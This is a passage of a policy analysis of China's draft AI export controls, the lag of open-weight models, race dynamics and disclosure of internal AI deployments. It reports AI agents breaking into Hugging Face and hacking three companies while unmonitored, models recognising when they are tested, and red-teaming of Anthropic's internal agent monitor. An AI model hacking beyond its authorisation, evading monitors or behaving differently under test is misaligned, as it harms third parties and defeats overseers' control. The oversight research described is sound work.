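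### One model and four ways to offer it abroad

Releasing a model's weights would count as a technology export under the draft controls, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, published with the announcement. The ministry lists open-sourcing among the kinds of export that would receive an automatic licence, with approval essentially on filing. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, so a developer would need permission to release a model's weights for the first time, but nobody would need it to copy them afterwards.

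The table applies the rules to the invented model with 2.4 trillion parameters, assuming that none of the prohibitions applies to it.

| How the developer offers the model | What foreigners receive | Duty since 16 October | Duty if the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for download | The weights | Registration, judging by what developers have done | An automatic licence |
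| Licenses the weights to one foreign company | The weights | Registration | A licence, with no automatic approval announced |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Answers only | Unclear | An automatic licence |
| Sells API access from servers in China | Answers only | Probably none | None |

The second row is odd because the developer could use an automatic licence to give the weights to everyone, but might have to wait for officials to approve a sale to one bank in Jakarta. It could publish the weights first and let the bank download them, but it would then have trouble charging for them. The ministry has not finished its list of simplified procedures, so it may yet remove this inconsistency.

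Automatic licensing may also be more limited than its name suggests. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear how immediate approval would work in practice. Akin says automatic licensing may be available for restricted technologies, so a developer couldn't use it to publish a prohibited one.

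Evidence from the first week suggests that officials do not want to stop open releases immediately. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licences. However, the news came from a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which had an interest in making the procedure look easy.

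### Why the draft favours API licensing

A Chinese developer that sells API access to a restricted model would not need a licence, because foreign customers would never receive the weights. If it published the weights instead, it would have to classify the model, file the right forms and rely on the ministry continuing to approve such releases automatically. Even if the ministry approved every application, API access would be the safer product to plan for, because the ministry couldn't refuse it.

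The American order of June 2026 worked the other way round, because it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's service as an export.

The advantage for API licensing has limits. Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to servers in China, and distance can make a service slow. A developer can reduce these problems by running the model on its own servers abroad, but then it needs an automatic licence, as it would for publishing the weights. It also needs enough chips to answer every customer's requests, whereas people who download a model supply their own. The chip shortage that pushed Chinese developers towards open weights will therefore lead some of them to keep publishing weights.

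The draft might also lead some developers with models close to the thresholds to release them openly sooner. ChinaTalk points out that weights published before the catalogue becomes final would already be public and therefore exempt. But developers would gain little by hurrying if automatic licences work as promised.

### What developers did

By mid-November several Chinese developers had become more careful about how they released their models. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

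Z.ai's precautions can't have been a response to the draft, because the company published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before Announcement 48. They might have been a response to the July talks, in which Z.ai took part. But a developer also has its own reasons to avoid blame for a wave of attacks, particularly if it wants to sell its models through American cloud companies, as Z.ai does.

Commercial motives explain Alibaba's decision at least as well as the draft does, even though the decision came after the draft. The draft would have given Alibaba an automatic licence to publish the weights, so the company had no legal need to withhold them. Alibaba has more revenue to protect as it approaches the frontier, and it can sell access through its cloud business. It had also withheld an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, which it offered only as a service in September 2025. Alibaba also attended the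 July talks, and the ministry may have pressured it privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

Government policy is more likely to have affected Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Making a model worse at hacking doesn't protect its developer's revenue, and it removes something some customers would pay for. The change also matches the draft's ban on exporting AI that can attack critical systems. However, both releases came within about a month of the draft, so if the developers made the changes by removing material from the training data, they probably started before the draft, perhaps after the July talks or the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason that month, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm.

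Developers can also keep publishing weights by reducing their models' abilities. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing hacking material from training data is a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness. Fine-tuning could still restore a model's ability to hack.

### A narrow security rule or a turn against openness

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft as a narrow security measure. It says companies could still freely export most AI technology, and that the ministry will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, an article in the state-run Global Times, calls the revision routine and lists other countries with similar rules. It also criticizes American investment restrictions, which it says led some funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China, and cites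 an AI video company that moved its whole team and technology to the United States.

The draft largely supports this reading because it exempts published models and promises automatic licences for new ones. A government that wanted to end open release would not have included those provisions.

Other observers see the draft as the start of a larger change. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* says it signalled a "potential shift" in China's long embrace of open-weight models. *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, from the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, similarly describes China as a champion of open source that is starting to change its position. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) quotes Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, who saw a world "getting more fragmented" in access to technology.

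The catalogue's history gives some support to these fears. ChinaTalk describes it as a toolbox of materials and techniques, such as rare-earth processing, that other countries struggle to get elsewhere. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to it after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

The controls would also cover more models each year without a change in the law. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models near or above one trillion parameters, so their next ones could pass two trillion. In September 2026, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. The top-ten test would cover China's strongest models however large models become.

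The narrow reading better describes what the government has done so far, since no developer is publicly known to have been refused permission to publish. But the draft would also give the government the power to license open releases, and officials could later slow the approvals or end the automatic ones. A first refusal or long delay of an ordinary open release would be strong evidence for the wider reading, and quick approval of a new model that leads the world's rankings would be strong evidence against it.

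### Countries that rely on Chinese models

Foreign users could keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded. Shivam, writing about Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen, says the uncertainty is about future releases. Colville expected new compliance requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

If Chinese developers move to APIs, users who chose open weights to avoid depending on a foreign supplier would lose that protection. If the developers keep publishing weights but the Chinese government controls the timing, users would still have a working model, though it would fall further behind with each delayed release.

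Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied cheaply to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a national telephone network, but a company that has adapted its software and trained its staff around one family of models would still find it expensive to switch.

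Beijing could also use access to Chinese models to reward friendly countries. The Commerce Ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That promise is worth little while anyone can download the same models, but it would become valuable if the best weights were available only under private licence. This would give Beijing a diplomatic reason to prefer licences to open release.

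Other suppliers could reduce foreign companies' dependence on Chinese models. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, India's Sarvam and other developers to build open frontier models. If those models are good enough, a Chinese restriction would mainly drive users away from Chinese developers. Otherwise, foreign companies would have to choose between an ageing Chinese model and API access to a newer one.

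## Whether closing slows the spread of capability, and what it costs

If Chinese developers moved from open weights to APIs, foreign companies could no longer download their newest models. Rivals could still learn to build similar ones, as developers in several countries matched GPT-4 after OpenAI stopped describing its methods. Closing can delay other developers but probably can't stop them, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

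### How capability spreads without publication

A developer that hides its methods still shows rivals what is possible as soon as it sells a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and explained only in general terms how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek-R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, with the largest version of Llama 3. Cost probably explains much of the difference, because DeepSeek could add reasoning to a large model it already had, while Meta had to pay for a very large new training run.

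Employees also carry knowledge from one company to another. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take the weights, but she remembers which experiments failed, and papers seldom report that. Several leading American developers are based in California, where the law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor. It is hard to measure how much knowledge spreads this way, since even the new employer may not know which of its ideas came from a recruit.

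Theft and leaks give the recipient a finished model at once. The first Llama's weights spread through a leak. Thefts are harder to count than leaks because a successful one may stay hidden for years, as Soviet atomic spying did.

A company can distil a rival's model using only its answers. The evidence on how much this helps is indirect. In the British and American government cyber tests, Kimi K3 led the open-weight models but trailed far behind the frontier American models. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. This could be so if the American models refused to write attack code, because a copier can't train on answers it never receives. Distillation would then transfer everyday abilities much better than restricted ones. But Kimi K3 might also have lagged because Moonshot had fewer chips or trained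 it on less hacking material.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag at three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four months for the period since January.

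By Epoch's figures, the best models have recently gained 14 to 15 points a year on the index, or about five points every four months. But Epoch puts the average gap in scores at eight points, or six to seven months of progress at that rate. The two figures can differ because scores rise in jumps. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's best model was six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 at the time, and the gap grew to almost eight points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

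The change from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models are falling behind. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5. Epoch has also revised the index since 2025, when it compared a seven-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, those models are less than three points apart.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20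 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than well-defended real ones. The result may already be out of date. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the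 lag has grown.

The lag also varies with the skill and the benchmark. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, but yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on another general index. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's four-month estimate to nearly eight. The same analysis warns that the gap could also be overstated, because testers often rent open-weight models from hosts that may run them badly.

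These estimates mainly compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use. If Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger unreleased models, as their employees told Axios, the true lag is longer.

But an open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Low prices also make up for some of the lag. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

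### What a short lag can show

The effect of secrecy is the difference between the actual lag and the lag there would have been without it. Nobody knows the second figure, so a four-month lag does not show that secrecy fails.

Suppose the leading developers had published their methods but not their weights, and followers had still needed two months to train their own versions. Keeping the methods secret would then account for two of the four months of lag. If a shortage of chips would have held followers back for four months anyway, the secrecy added no delay. Even a lag of two years wouldn't prove that secrecy works, because a chip shortage could also explain it. Withholding the weights must cause some delay, at least for users who can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, because publishing them would cut the lag to zero immediately.

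The leading developers also help their followers by selling access to their models, because customers can distil them. The measured lag therefore reflects both secrecy and sales, and it might grow if developers kept their best models for internal use.

A fair test would compare published methods with withheld ones that cost about the same to reproduce, but few such pairs exist. OpenAI published GPT-2's method in February 2019, and two graduates released a full-size copy six months later. It withheld the details of o1-preview in 2024, and DeepSeek published a rival four months later. The shorter gap doesn't show that secrecy speeds up copying, because far more money and talent went into competing with OpenAI in 2024 than in 2019.

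The value of a few months' lag depends on what defenders can do in that time. AISI describes the cyber lag as preparation time, because companies with access to the best closed models can repair their software before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix a browser, but it is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so a developer worried about pathogens can't rely on such a lag.

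### Openness and the leader's chance to pause

Defenders of secrecy also want to give the leading developer time. Bostrom argued that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer by removing a developer's lead in algorithms. In a close race, the leader can't slow down without losing its place.

Bostrom was particularly concerned with safety work that developers can do only once a system is nearly finished. If that work takes six months and the nearest rival is two months behind, a careless rival may overtake a leader that stops to do it. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system worse, for example by making it a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept that handicap for a while, but in a large group of close competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

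This is a strong argument against publishing the methods behind the most advanced systems, but a weaker one for what the closed developers have done so far, because closing has not given any of them a long lead over the others. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a closed model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. The highest and lowest of these scores are about five weeks apart at the recent rate of progress. For a developer that wants to pause, these rivals matter more than an open-weight developer four months behind.

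Some pauses are still possible despite competition. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). But a short pause after an accident is much easier than a six-month pause over a danger that rivals might not believe in.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about races into a mathematical model. There are *n* teams. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and the team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its result is

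**score = c − s**

The team with the highest score builds the AI, succeeding with probability *s* and otherwise causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. When the maximum *µ* is small, capability matters less compared with recklessness, because a careless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

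Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and suppose at first that neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has half a chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning, and so its expected payoff, by 0.005. But it would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. Since neither team gains by cutting safety, both stay at complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

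If each team knows its own capability, its best choice is *s* = *c*/2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75. Weak teams take the largest risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. Averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one wins, and its safety level depends on its lead:

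**s = (lead over the second team) / e, up to a maximum of 1**

A team with a capability of 1.5 that sees a rival at 1.3 can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without risking its lead, and at that level the risk of disaster is 80%. If the rival were at 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety. On average the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%. Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger because teams learn exactly when reducing safety would help them win. Without that knowledge, they have to weigh the close races against the easy ones, and in this example the extra risk isn't worthwhile.

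The table gives the risk of disaster for this case and three others, calculated from the same model.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

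Publishing methods could increase the risk by making teams' capabilities more equal, which is roughly what happens when *µ* falls from 2 to 1, and by bringing in more teams. More knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, but in the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, the race is safer if every team knows everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

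These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's safety matters, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams make their choices once and can't reach agreements. Real developers release model after model, and customers may punish a reckless developer, so safety can sometimes help a company compete.

The model's ban on agreements matters most for openness. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and admitted that secrecy can get in the way of trust. If developers agreed to slow down together, each would need to know what the others were doing to check that they had kept their word. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about announcing capabilities during an uncontrolled race, but offers little guidance on disclosure under an enforceable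 agreement.

### Less help from outsiders

Outside researchers can't study a model's internals without its weights or special permission. AISI notes that its Model Transparency team relies partly on open weights. Researchers can use weaker open-weight models for much of this work, but they may miss problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from helping rivals build better models, so its effect on the balance between safety and capability isn't obvious. Bostrom suggested that secrecy probably hurts safety work more than capability work. Developers find out quickly if a system doesn't work, but they can wrongly believe it is safe for much longer, and outsiders are less likely to share their optimism.

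Recent tests support him. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave British and American government testers unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to improve the safeguards. These examples show that a developer can get outside help without publishing its weights, but in each case the developer chose whom to invite and what to show them.

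*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended reducing that dependence by protecting whistleblowers and giving independent testers a "safe harbor" from legal action over good-faith research. A safe harbor works best for products the public can use. It does little for researchers who can't access an internal-only model, so whistleblowers matter more for those models.

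### Models that nobody outside can examine

A model that stays inside a company can still do harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, is about governing such models. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, the dangers include a model exploiting its privileged access to the company's weights and training systems, and a few insiders misusing a very capable model without anyone outside knowing.

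The accidents of 2026 make the first danger more credible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had deliberately left their safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag their actions. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring it uses for its public versions. Gioino reported that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said such incidents suggest the tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models internally. Developers have good reasons to switch off some safeguards, since they can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But such tests then need stronger containment, which both companies lacked.

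Testing before release has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often recognise when they are being tested. Public use gives a developer a second chance to find what its tests missed, because millions of people try things its staff never thought of. A company that never releases a model avoids exposing the public to it, but its own staff go on relying on the model without that second check.

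Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The reports would cover models the company also sells, because staff may use them with more freedom and fewer safeguards. If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures apply, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond. They would also ask what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This share would be especially useful to know because a flaw that a model introduces into its successor's training could outlast the model.

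California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision. But the summaries are confidential, and neither law specifies in detail what developers must disclose about that use.

A false statement about an internal model damages a company only if somebody can discover that it was false, and few outsiders can. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports create a written record that regulators can hold against them. Pressure to disclose bad findings may also discourage a company from looking for them, as the same paper acknowledges.

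### False confidence and concentrated power

A developer that trusts secrecy may neglect its other defences. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. If a company protects a dangerous model mainly by keeping its weights private, a single theft removes most of the protection. The company would be wiser to plan for a possible leak, for example by warning software makers early about the flaws the model can exploit.

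Openness can also produce false confidence, because publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will examine them. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open-source code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

Secrecy also favours large organisations. Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Building advanced AI requires *k* separate ideas, and each researcher has each idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers that shares nothing with outsiders has every idea within *y* years with probability

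**P = (1 − exp(−r × n × y))ᵏ**

If *r* × *y* = 0.1 and three ideas are needed, a lone researcher has a 0.09% chance of success and a group of ten has a 25% chance, almost 300 times as high. If everyone had published and only one idea were missing, the lone researcher's chance would be about 10% and the group's 63%, less than seven times as high. Computing power now limits small groups much more than this model allows, so publication alone wouldn't put them on equal terms. But secrecy increases a large developer's advantage and leaves fewer outsiders who understand the technology well enough to challenge how the developer uses it. Forethought raised a similar concern about a single government project.

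### Sharing findings without sharing weights

Many of the drawbacks of closing come from hiding information that isn't needed to copy a model. A developer could therefore publish its safety research and describe its models' abilities while keeping the weights private. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

That condition is hard to meet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research. It also made chatbots much more useful and contributed to ChatGPT's commercial success. A technique that makes a model do what its users want is good for both safety and business, so a company may withhold it for commercial reasons, or publish it and help a rival catch up.

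The difficulty varies with the information. The table draws mostly on Charnock and colleagues' proposals.

| Information | How outsiders could use it | What else it could reveal or cause | Possible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How internal models' abilities differ from public ones | To prepare for new dangers | Rivals might speed up | The public, in general terms |
| Share of computing spent on internal models | To judge how fast AI research is becoming automated | The company's strategy, and rivals might speed up | Regulators, or the public in summary |
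| Methods for shaping a model's behaviour | To make other models safer | A way to make a more useful product | The public |
| Details of monitoring systems | To find weaknesses | A guide to evading the monitors | Trusted testers |

Information about particular attacks is easier to separate from information about training methods. A company that finds a way around the safeguards on several developers' models can report it the way researchers report software flaws, while revealing almost nothing about how it trained its own model.

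Information about capabilities is harder to share safely. Governments and software makers need advance warning of new capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the same warning could make rivals take more risks. Developers can partly avoid this problem by choosing who receives the information. The model is about what competitors know, so a confidential report to a regulator shouldn't intensify the race unless it leaks. The problem is smaller for AI models already on sale, because rivals can test them.

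Confidential reporting requires the public to trust both the company and the regulator. An independent reviewer who publishes a summary is a reasonable compromise between confidential and public reporting. In 2026 METR carried out the first such review across companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Such a review is much better evidence than a company's own report, but the companies took part voluntarily, and one with something to hide could refuse next time.
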